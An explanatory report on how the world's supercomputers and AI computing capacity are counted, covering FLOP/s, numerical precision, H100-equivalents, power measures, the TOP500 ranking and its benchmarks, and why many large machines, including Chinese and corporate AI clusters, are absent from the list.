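# Counting the World's Supercomputers and AI Computing Capacity

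## What counts as a supercomputer, and how is computing power measured?

A supercomputer is a computer that ranks among the fastest of its time at numerical calculation. Governments and universities have used them for decades to forecast the weather, model molecules and simulate nuclear weapons. More recently, companies have built very large ones for artificial intelligence (AI). No authority keeps a register of them all, so people who try to count them rely on partial evidence: benchmark results that operators choose to submit, company announcements, building permits, satellite photographs and chip makers' financial accounts. Their totals depend on what they treat as one machine and which unit they use to measure computing power.

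### From chip to machine

The basic part of a supercomputer is the processor chip. A central processing unit (CPU) handles general work, and most of the largest machines pair CPUs with chips that do simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. The best-known of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video graphics. An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic used to train AI models (fit them to data) and run them afterwards (inference). Epoch AI, a research institute that produces much of the public data in this field, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*.

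Manufacturers mount several chips together in a server. Nvidia offers its H100 chip in servers of four or eight. Links inside each server carry 900 gigabytes per second between chips, and a separate network, InfiniBand, connects the servers. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips. Announced chip counts can be ambiguous. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so an announcement of 50,000 GB200s might mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses the lower number in most cases, based on checks against other sources.

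The network turns thousands of servers into one computer. When a company trains a large model, each chip works on its own share of the calculation and then has to exchange results with the others before the next step can start, so a slow link anywhere leaves chips idle. It is therefore doubtful whether a hall full of AI chips with a poor network counts as a supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts it, partly because public reports almost never describe the network and partly because an owner can upgrade it for about 10 to 20 percent of the machine's cost. The paper calls these machines "AI supercomputers", while Epoch AI's version of the dataset now calls them "GPU clusters". Both terms refer to an AI cluster, a large set of AI chips on one campus.

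### FLOP/s and precision

The standard measure of speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. A teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸.

A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The long form is more exact but takes more memory and more work. Scientific simulations mostly use 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers. Developers trained them mainly at 32 bits until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision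 doubles a chip's speed, as a rough rule.

An H100's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's specification gives 67 teraflop/s at 64 bits, 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. The last two figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI halves such figures because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs don't use the shortcut. That leaves about 990 teraflop/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8. Since 1,979 is also the 16-bit figure with sparsity, confusing the two causes an error of a factor of two. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. This holds exactly between 16 and 8 bits, but between 64 and 16 bits the H100 speeds up almost fifteenfold instead of fourfold.

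That jump is the main difference between hardware for AI and hardware for simulation. LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and still held it in November (TOP500, 2026). It contains no GPUs. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that its LX2 processor delivers 60.3 teraflop/s at 64 bits and draws 690 watts. The H100 is similar at that precision, delivering 67 teraflop/s and drawing up to 700 watts. But the LX2 lacks the dedicated low-precision circuits that give the H100 its fifteenfold gain, so it would be far less useful to an AI developer.

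The categories of scientific and AI supercomputer overlap. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran Summit for science, but the machine had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, and Pilz and colleagues rank it as the leading AI supercomputer of 2019.

### Peak speed, benchmark speed and useful work

Theoretical peak speed, which TOP500 labels Rpeak, is the number of processors multiplied by the peak speed of each, and requires no test. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 per processor, or 45,360 processors. At 60.3 teraflop/s each, their combined peak is 2.735 exaflop/s, close to the 2.736 in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

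Benchmark speed is the speed a machine reaches on a set task. The TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which involves solving a very large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. LineShine's HPL result, which the list calls Rmax, was 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80 percent of its peak. Two companion tests give quite different numbers. In HPL-MxP, the machine can do much of a similar calculation at lower precision. HPCG spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, as many real scientific programs do. The table compares LineShine with El Capitan, the American machine it displaced.

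| Benchmark (exaflop/s) | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, 64-bit | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| HPCG, memory-heavy | 0.0220 | 0.0174 |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on the first test and less than half as fast on the second. Experts likewise told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that first place on the list does not mean China has the fastest computer for AI. The HPCG result is perhaps more sobering, because LineShine leads the world on that test while using 0.8 percent of its peak speed.

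Most AI clusters have no benchmark result, so analysts use peak speed instead, which is the number of chips times the speed on the data sheet. This overstates useful work by an amount that varies between machines, partly because their networks and software differ. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, though its peak speed is higher. For inference, memory often matters more than arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference tasks because it reads memory so quickly.

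Epoch AI has begun to measure inference separately, using an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The practical reason to use peak FLOP/s is that it is still the only figure available for nearly every chip, but it was a poor guide to the growth in agentic inference capacity.

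### H100-equivalents

Totals in FLOP/s run to twenty digits or more, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 chip at a stated precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and measures speed at 8-bit precision because major laboratories now use it to train and run models.

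The number of H100-equivalents is a chip's speed divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the same example.

Whole machines can also be measured in H100-equivalents. Summit's peak at 16 bits was 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and an H100's is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵, so Summit was equivalent to roughly 3,500 H100s. Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. The two chips have the same peak speed, so Colossus was equivalent to 200,000 H100s. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, therefore had less than 2 percent of the peak speed of Colossus, the leading machine six years later. (A footnote in Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹,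 but the exponent must be a mistake, since they also put Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ and at more than fifty times Summit.)

The H100-equivalent has no standard definition, and a machine's total depends on the numerical precision used. Summit's chips have no 8-bit mode for the matrix arithmetic of AI. In such cases Epoch AI compares the old chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which lowers Summit's total to about 1,750 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues do their trend analysis at 16 bits, while Epoch AI's databases of sites and chip sales use 8. The newest chips raise the same problem at 4 bits. The think tank IFP estimated that if no American chips reached China, the United States would have a 21-fold to 49-fold lead over China in AI computing capacity produced in 2026, depending on whether the calculation used the 4-bit or the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

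Epoch AI argues that the choice of precision seldom matters much, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. That seems right for chips of the H100's generation. Total Processing Performance, a rival unit, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, and the H100 scores the same on it at 16 bits as at 8. The argument is weak for old chips without an 8-bit mode, for new ones with a fast 4-bit mode, and for any comparison with 64-bit scientific machines, so a count of H100-equivalents should be reported with the precision used.

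### IT power and facility power

Electric power is the other common measure of size, and it is often easier for outsiders to find out. It also comes in several versions. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, including the AI chips and the CPUs, memory, storage and network around them. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and would be 1 if there were no overhead.

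Epoch AI estimates the power used at each layer from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For example, 100,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each use 100 megawatts (MW). The complete servers need 1.53 times as much, or 153 MW. Switches and other equipment between the servers raise this by a factor of 1.14, to 174 MW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.4, the facility needs 244 MW. The same data center can therefore be listed as 100 MW or 244 MW, depending on whether the figure covers only the chips or the whole facility.

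Engineers normally calculate PUE from the energy used over a period such as a year. By that measure, Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. But a builder has to provide enough power for the hottest hour with every chip busy. For this "peak PUE", Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and 1.4 elsewhere. The 99 sites in its database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI estimates that such sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

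The multipliers are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues multiply chip power by 2.03 to get total IT power. For Colossus, with 700-watt chips and a PUE of 1.10, that gives 313 MW, close to the 300 MW they report. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses 1.82 instead, which would give 280 MW. TOP500 entries, such as LineShine's 42.2 MW, give the average draw during the benchmark run, and Pilz and colleagues raise those figures by half to estimate the peak.

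Power also does not convert into computing capacity at a fixed rate. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, and Oracle's at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. But the chips at Abilene do more arithmetic per watt, so Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and New Carlisle's at only 818,000.

### Owner, user and host country

A country's measured computing capacity depends on whether chips are counted by owner, user or location. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The cloud company Aolani, rather than ByteDance, acquires the servers, according to *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (The Manila Times, 2026). Aolani is based in Singapore, according to *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered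 AI Chips* (Law, 2026). If the plan went ahead, a table of capacity by country could list the chips under Singapore by owner, China by user or Malaysia by location.

The company that owns a supercomputer is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies. Much of what Google owns is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or needs it for other things. A supercomputer's location is easier to establish than its owner or user, since the building shows up in satellite photographs. The user is the hardest to identify because, as Epoch AI notes, the rental terms for any particular site are often secret.

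### Four things to count

Researchers have settled on four units, and each has its own databases.

| Unit | What makes one entry | Speed on record |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarked machine | A system whose operator ran HPL and submitted the result | Measured, at 64 bits |
| AI cluster | AI chips on one campus, above a minimum total speed | Peak, usually compared at 16 bits |
| AI data center (site) | One or more buildings, as a rule less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or operator | Peak at 8 bits, mostly inferred from power |
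| AI chip sold | One chip that its designer has delivered | Peak at 8 bits |

Chip sales give by far the largest total. The five biggest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips' combined capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total includes chips not yet installed and chips since retired, so not all of this capacity is in use.

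The other totals are smaller mainly because they include only machines or buildings that somebody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, and that its cluster database covered 10 to 20 percent in early 2025. The TOP500 is incomplete in a different way, since it lists only machines whose operators took part.

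Sites and clusters do not match one to one either. A site's buildings may not share a network, so one site can contain several clusters. The four counts also overlap. Abilene appears in both Epoch AI's cluster database and its later site database, and its chips are included in the sales figures, so adding the totals together would count it three times.

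## How does the TOP500 rank supercomputers, and what does it show?

The TOP500, published every June and November since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest computers whose operators have submitted a result on the HPL benchmark. No other count of large computers has used one method for as long.

### How the list began

Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim began publishing yearly statistics on supercomputers in 1986. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, he counted the machines sold by the main makers of vector computers. A vector computer applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and in the 1980s nearly everyone used "supercomputer" to mean this kind of machine.

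In 1993 Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier gave up the fixed definition and decided to list the 500 fastest machines of the moment, whatever their design. They published the first list in June at a conference in Mannheim, in cooperation with Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, as Meuer recounts in *The TOP500 Project of the Universities Mannheim and Tennessee*. They meant it to be a one-time exercise, but out of curiosity they compiled a second list that November, and comparing the two was useful enough that they kept going. Strohmaier and Dongarra still compile the list, now with Martin Meuer and Horst Simon.

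The first machine to rank No. 1 was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It had 1,024 processors and reached 59.7 gigaflop/s, or 59.7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Its maker, Thinking Machines, had built five of the top ten.

The founders needed a test with published results for almost every large computer, and Linpack, which Dongarra had introduced, was the obvious candidate. It measures only how fast a machine solves one kind of mathematical problem. According to TOP500's own *About* page, people have criticized the choice "from the very beginning".

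### What a submission contains

An operator who wants a place on the list first runs HPL. The operator chooses the problem size and may tune the software to the machine, and there is no minimum run time. HPL then prints the problem size, time and speed. It also checks its answer by putting it back into the equations, and prints "PASSED" if the remaining error is small enough. In an example from SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, written for a student competition, a problem with 102,144 equations took 515 seconds at 1,380 gigaflop/s.

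The operator then fills in a form on the TOP500 website with the manufacturer, model, site, country, year of installation, field of use, number of processors and memory. For the November 2026 list, new entries were due by October 24 and the machine had to be in place by November 1. The published entry normally gives Rmax (the HPL speed), Rpeak (the theoretical peak) and Nmax (the problem size that gave the best speed). It often omits power consumption, as it does for Microsoft's Eagle, the seventh-fastest machine. Rpeak can understate a machine's peak speed, because TOP500 calculates it from the processor's advertised clock rate and some processors can temporarily run faster than that.

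Under the TOP500 (2026) rules, the compilers compare each submission with other sources of information. They also draw a random sample of the 500 entries and ask whoever submitted each sampled machine to put them in direct contact with the site. This gives them a fair idea of the quality of the list as a whole. It does not guarantee any single entry, although the compilers may verify any result themselves and can remove a machine without giving a reason.

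The TOP500 entry for LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, contains a small sign that the checking can be light. The entry's Nhalf field should hold the problem size at which the machine runs at half its best speed. The value listed, 29,880,729, is Nmax divided by the cube root of two, correct to the last digit, which is the size of a problem that needs half as many operations. Somebody apparently calculated the number instead of measuring it. This casts little doubt on LineShine's speed, because Nhalf has no effect on the ranking and El Capitan's entry has a zero there.

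A listed machine must also be a general-purpose system, able to solve a range of scientific problems, and it must stay in use for an extended period. The compilers exclude any computer assembled only to run Linpack. They also limit machines at manufacturers' own sites to 5 percent of each manufacturer's total installed performance, because the list is meant to describe the market and a manufacturer could otherwise fill it with its own stock.

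### The HPL calculation

HPL solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The coefficients are random numbers, nearly all nonzero. The program eliminates the unknowns one at a time, as in school algebra. To remove the first unknown, it subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others. There are about n other equations with about n coefficients each, and each coefficient requires one multiplication and one subtraction, so this step takes about 2n² operations. The next step has one fewer equation and unknown, and takes about 2(n − 1)² operations. All the steps together take about (2/3)n³. Solving for the unknowns at the end adds a number of operations that grows only with n², which is small by comparison when n is large.

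The speed is this number of operations divided by the time the run took. Because TOP500 publishes both n and the speed, anyone can also work backward to the time, as the engineer Glenn Lockwood points out. LineShine solved a problem with n = 37,647,359:

- (2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10²² operations
- 3.56 × 10²² operations ÷ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 16,200 seconds, or about 4.5 hours

At an average of 42.2 MW, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

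The size of n depends mainly on memory. The coefficients form a table of n × n numbers, and each number takes 8 bytes at 64-bit precision, so LineShine needed 11.3 petabytes (1 petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes) to hold them. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the machine's total memory as about 13 petabytes. Operators like to fill the memory because a larger problem raises the score. The arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so the processors do more arithmetic for each number they fetch. El Capitan has less than half as much memory, and Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) give its n as 24,768,000, which works out to a run of about 1.6 hours.

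Dongarra's report also contains the fullest public description of LineShine's hardware. The machine has 22,680 nodes, which are roughly equivalent to servers, and each has two LX2 processors. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in its package and another 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The machine fills about 90 cabinets and takes up 333 square meters of floor space. Dongarra notes that the Chinese builders have not said who manufactures the LX2 or by what process.

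HPL's rules fix the method as well as the problem. Every run must use LU factorization with partial pivoting. This is the elimination just described, with the program picking the equation with the largest coefficient at each step to keep rounding errors small. The score assumes (2/3)n³ operations, so TOP500 bans ways of multiplying matrices that need fewer, such as Strassen's method. An operator who used one would finish sooner and get credit for arithmetic that the machine never did. TOP500 also bans calculating at low precision and refining the answer afterward.

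A more recent rule bans software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with integer arithmetic. It does not appear in the 2015 rules reprinted in R&D World's *Call for Participation in the 46th TOP500 List*. The ban matters more as AI chips spread, because imitation would let them use their fast low-precision circuits and could raise their scores considerably. The ban keeps HPL measuring what it measured in 1993, but it also means the score leaves out most of what modern AI chips can do.

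### HPCG, HPL-MxP and the Green500

The TOP500 also publishes three other rankings alongside its main list, which partly make up for HPL's narrowness. The table shows results from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for the five machines above one exaflop/s and for Fugaku, a Japanese machine that led the list in 2020. The run times are calculated from n and the HPL speed, as in the LineShine example.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL as share of peak | HPL run (hours) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
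|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 80% | 4.5 | 22.00 | 7.92 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 64% | 1.6 | 17.41 | 16.7 | 60.9 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 66% | 2.1 | 14.05 | 11.4 | 55.0 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 51% | 4.4 | 5.61 | 11.6 | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 82% | 2.1 | no result | 7.92 | 63.3 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 0.442 | 82% | 4.0 | 16.00 | 2.0 | 14.8 |

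HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) depends heavily on memory because nearly all the coefficients in its equations are zero, so the processor does little arithmetic on each number before it has to fetch the next one from memory. Such "sparse" systems come up in physical simulation, where each point of a grid interacts only with its neighbors. Fugaku ranks third on HPCG, although its HPL speed is less than a quarter of El Capitan's. HPCG's developers say they intend it as an alternative ranking and do not want to eliminate HPL.

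HPCG scores are far lower than HPL scores, but they may be closer to the performance scientists get from their own programs. Dongarra describes a simulation of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons, that ran at 24.4 petaflop/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. That is 1.1 percent of those nodes' combined peak, much closer to LineShine's share of peak on HPCG than on HPL. This is only one program, though, and a brain simulation moves an unusual amount of data, so others will do better.

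Cozma also takes LineShine's HPCG result as evidence that it is not a "LINPACK-special", a machine designed to score well on Linpack and little else, as earlier Chinese machines were suspected of being. That seems right. LineShine's HPCG score is 1.0 percent of its HPL score, about the same ratio as for El Capitan and Frontier. Sunway TaihuLight, which led the list in 2017, reached 93 petaflop/s on HPL and 0.37 on HPCG, or 0.4 percent. Researchers have also used LineShine for 14 entries connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work on supercomputers, and six of them became finalists.

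HPL-MxP allows a method that HPL forbids, in which the machine does the elimination in low precision and then improves the answer step by step until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. El Capitan is 9.2 times as fast on this test as on HPL, while LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast. LineShine could hardly have gained more than fourfold with 16-bit arithmetic, because its processors' peak at 16 bits is four times their peak at 64. CHIE-4, a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips at the Japanese company SoftBank, gained the most. In June 2026 it ranked 21st on HPL with 0.135 exaflop/s and seventh on HPL-MxP with 3.3 exaflop/s, which is 24 times as fast. HPL-MxP is therefore a better guide than HPL for machines with AI chips.

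The Green500 ranks the same computers by HPL speed per watt. KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, led it in June 2026 with 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt. The machines in second and third place have the same architecture, and so does JUPITER Booster, which is more than 300 times as fast as KAIROS and reaches 63.3 gigaflop/s per watt. In its announcement, TOP500 attributes the order of the first three to size, saying that smaller machines consistently do better when the technology is identical. ROMEO-2025, in second place, is an exception because it is larger than the Levante extension in third.

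The Green500's efficiency figures are also not fully comparable. KAIROS's listed speed and power, 3.05 petaflop/s and 46 kilowatts, give only 66 gigaflop/s per watt. The higher figure probably comes from a separate run that the operators tuned to save electricity. LineShine's 52.1 follows directly from its listed speed and power, but its power was measured at level 1, the least demanding of three grades. Small differences on the Green500 therefore mean little, though the gap between Aurora and the rest is too large for differences in measurement to explain.

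### The November 2026 list

TOP500 published its 68th list on November 16, 2026. The top ten had not changed since June, and five machines still exceeded one exaflop/s. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history "by a wide margin".

The speed needed to get onto the list still rose by 7.3 percent in half a year, from 2.662 petaflop/s in June to 2.857 now. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports these figures in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026). The threshold for the top 50 rose faster, by 12 percent, to 55.8 petaflop/s. The fastest newcomer was HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, which entered in 12th place with 343 petaflop/s.

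All 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4 percent more than in June 2026. The total had grown far more between November 2025 and June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, and LineShine alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of that increase. The total depends heavily on a few machines, with the top ten contributing half of it and the five above one exaflop/s contributing 38 percent. One large submission can therefore sharply raise growth in an otherwise slow year. The entry threshold is a steadier measure of what ordinary computing centers are buying.

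Turnover has been low for some time. A 2021 press report, *A new supercomputer has joined the top five most powerful devices*, puts the number of new systems at about 300 in 2007, 44 in November 2020 and 58 in June 2021. TOP500 (2020) confirms that the November 2020 figure was a record low at the time. There were about 47 new systems in November 2023, judging by the shares in ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023), and nine of them ranked in the top 25. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports 45 in November 2025. The whole TOP500 would turn over in less than a year at 300 new systems per list, but would take more than nine years at 27.

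These are counts of new submissions, not of new supercomputers, and many operators never submit, as The Next Platform also stresses. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether computing centers are keeping their machines longer or losing interest in the ranking.

### Growth on one measure since 1993

The TOP500's greatest strength is that its measure has stayed the same for 33 years. The CM-5 in 1993 and LineShine in 2026 both solved dense linear equations at 64-bit precision, and the TOP500 calculated both speeds using the same operation count for a given number of equations. Few technologies have such a long record of measured performance. A result also shows that the whole computer works, including its network, which a chip count or building permit cannot show. The TOP500 also records each machine's hardware, so the list can be used to track changes in design. The number of machines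 with accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) rose from 255 in November 2025 to 291 a year later, or 58 percent of the list.

Results sometimes change for machines already on the list. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that El Capitan reached 1.742 exaflop/s in June 2025, and TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) reported 1.809 that November. This remeasurement raised the top speed by 4 percent without any new supercomputer, though such revisions make no difference over decades.

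The leading machine's speed grew 37-million-fold in the 33 years from the CM-5 to LineShine, or 1.70 times a year on average. Benhari and colleagues (2024) give a much lower rate, 1.45 times a year from 1994 to 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the list. At that rate, the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflop/s would have grown to about 1.6 petaflop/s by November 2020, barely enough to enter the list, since the 500th machine had 1.32. Fugaku, in first place, had 442 petaflop/s. The 1.45 may describe some other quantity or come from a different way of fitting the trend, but it is not a suitable figure for the historical growth of the top machine's HPL speed.

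It does come close to the recent rate, however. Up to TaihuLight in November 2017, the leader's speed grew by a factor of 1.79 a year. From TaihuLight to LineShine in November 2026, it grew by a factor of 1.42 a year. The recent figure depends on the starting point, because the top speed jumps when a new machine takes first place. Starting from Fugaku, which made a large jump in 2020, gives 1.31. Both recent rates are well below the earlier one, so growth has slowed, though it is uncertain by how much.

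The rest of the list has slowed down too, and more so at the bottom than at the top.

| HPL speed | November 2020 | November 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 442 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 1.31 times |
| All 500 machines | 2.43 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.42 times |
| 500th machine | 1.32 petaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 1.14 times |

The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and links it to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about then, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without the chip using more power. Afterward, extra speed increasingly required more chips and electricity, which favors the few sites that can pay for both. This may help explain why the speed of the 500th machine has only about doubled in six years, while the total has grown eightfold.

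## Which large machines are missing from the TOP500, and why?

The TOP500 gives an incomplete picture of the world's large computers for two reasons. Many operators never submit a result, so their machines are absent. The list's benchmark, HPL, also tests only 64-bit arithmetic, so the list is a poor guide to how useful its machines are for AI. HPL would still be the wrong test for AI hardware if every company took part, and a better test would not give companies a reason to take part.

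### Companies

Companies own most of the largest AI clusters and have little reason to submit them to the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues point out that an HPL run ties up a machine and engineers that could otherwise be used to train or run AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, likewise calls HPL a distraction for the owners of private clusters. An entry would also show competitors how large a company's biggest machine is. A company that wants publicity can instead write a blog post about a new cluster and choose which details to include.

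The run itself would not be very expensive. xAI's Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. If that hardware lasts four years, each hour costs about $200,000, and a run as long as LineShine's 4.5 hours would cost about $0.9 million. Preparation could cost far more. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, Scott Atchley, chief technology officer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalls that Frontier was reaching only about half its intended speed shortly before the deadline for the mid-2022 list. Engineers held daily calls with the manufacturers until they found the fault, which took one line of code to fix. A week of such work on Colossus would use about $34 million of machine time. Reaching an exaflop/s was one of Oak Ridge's targets for Frontier, but an AI company would gain little from a good score.

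The missing clusters would probably change the top of the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters (via The Express Tribune) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their machines. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Microsoft's Eagle has about 14,700 H100s, judging by its peak speed, and its HPL score is 0.561 exaflop/s, or about 38 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, Colossus would reach 7.7 exaflop/s, three and a half times LineShine's score, and any cluster with more than about 57,000 H100s would outscore LineShine.

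This estimate is somewhat generous, because the hardware has to run for hours without a serious failure, which gets harder as the number of chips grows. It also doesn't apply to every AI cluster. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no circuits for fast 64-bit matrix arithmetic, so some of the largest AI sites might score poorly even if their owners took part.

Some companies do submit machines, such as Microsoft's Eagle and SoftBank's CHIE-4. Microsoft rents out computers, so a high rank is useful advertising, but one entry reveals little about its other machines.

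### China

insideHPC reported in November 2025 that China was known to have several exascale-class machines, meaning machines that reach roughly one exaflop/s, but no longer took part in the TOP500. Accounts of when it stopped differ by seven years. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, puts the date at 2016. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) has 2019, Pilz and colleagues have 2022, and Reuters has 2023.

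The dates may refer to different events. TaihuLight, the last Chinese leader before LineShine, dates from 2016, so Lockwood's date fits the end of record-breaking entries. It can't be the end of all entries, because ServerNews reports that chips from the Chinese maker Hygon appeared in a new system in November 2018. Reuters is wrong that China traded the title with the United States and Japan until 2023, since no Chinese machine led the list between TaihuLight and LineShine. Most likely, China's leading centers held back their largest machines after 2016 and other submissions stopped by 2022 or 2023, though the 2019 date is harder to explain.

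The usual explanation is fear of American sanctions. The US government keeps an Entity List of organizations that American companies may not supply without a license. It added the supercomputer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers, citing military use of their machines. At the June 2026 conference where TOP500 announced LineShine's first place, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese TOP500 entries with names on the Entity List. Lockwood concludes that the United States turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The match is some evidence that submitting a result led to sanctions, but it is not proof, because American officials would probably have noticed China's largest computing centers anyway.

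LineShine's builders had less to lose, because they used a Chinese-designed processor and network. Dongarra heard on a visit to China that the machine had no government funding and that its designers therefore felt free to submit it, according to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes. Lockwood doubts this, since nobody has said who else paid for such a specialized machine. He also heard that the designers had to fight with officials for permission.

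LineShine's entry put China back in first place, but TOP500 received none of China's other large machines for the November 2026 edition. The one notable newcomer was CTyun HPC, a cloud system from the state company China Telecom that also uses Chinese chips. A machine can also run for months before it appears on the list. Lockwood estimates that LineShine came online at the end of 2025, so El Capitan may have held first place for up to half a year after a faster machine was running.

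### Academic sites and retired machines

The Next Platform names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois and China's national laboratories as sites that boycott the TOP500, even if they run HPL while testing a new machine. If a site runs the test anyway, the burden of running it can't explain the site's absence from the list. The Next Platform gives no reason for the boycott, but Dongarra acknowledged in 2002 that HPL is one application and produces one number. A center that chose its machine for other kinds of work may not want that number to represent it.

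The list also loses machines when they retire. Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap* that retired systems were leaving the list in November 2025 long before faster ones would have pushed them off the bottom. Retired hardware sometimes still works. Oak Ridge shut down Summit because manufacturers don't want to support software for machines that old, although universities and companies asked to keep using it. Atchley says IBM then sold part of Summit to an oil and gas company, which still uses it.

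### Eagle and Fugaku

Even for machines on the list, an HPL score can be a badly misleading measure of AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which ranked fifth and seventh in November 2025.

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL speed, 64-bit (FLOP/s) | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 times |
| Peak speed, 8-bit (operations per second) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6.7 times |
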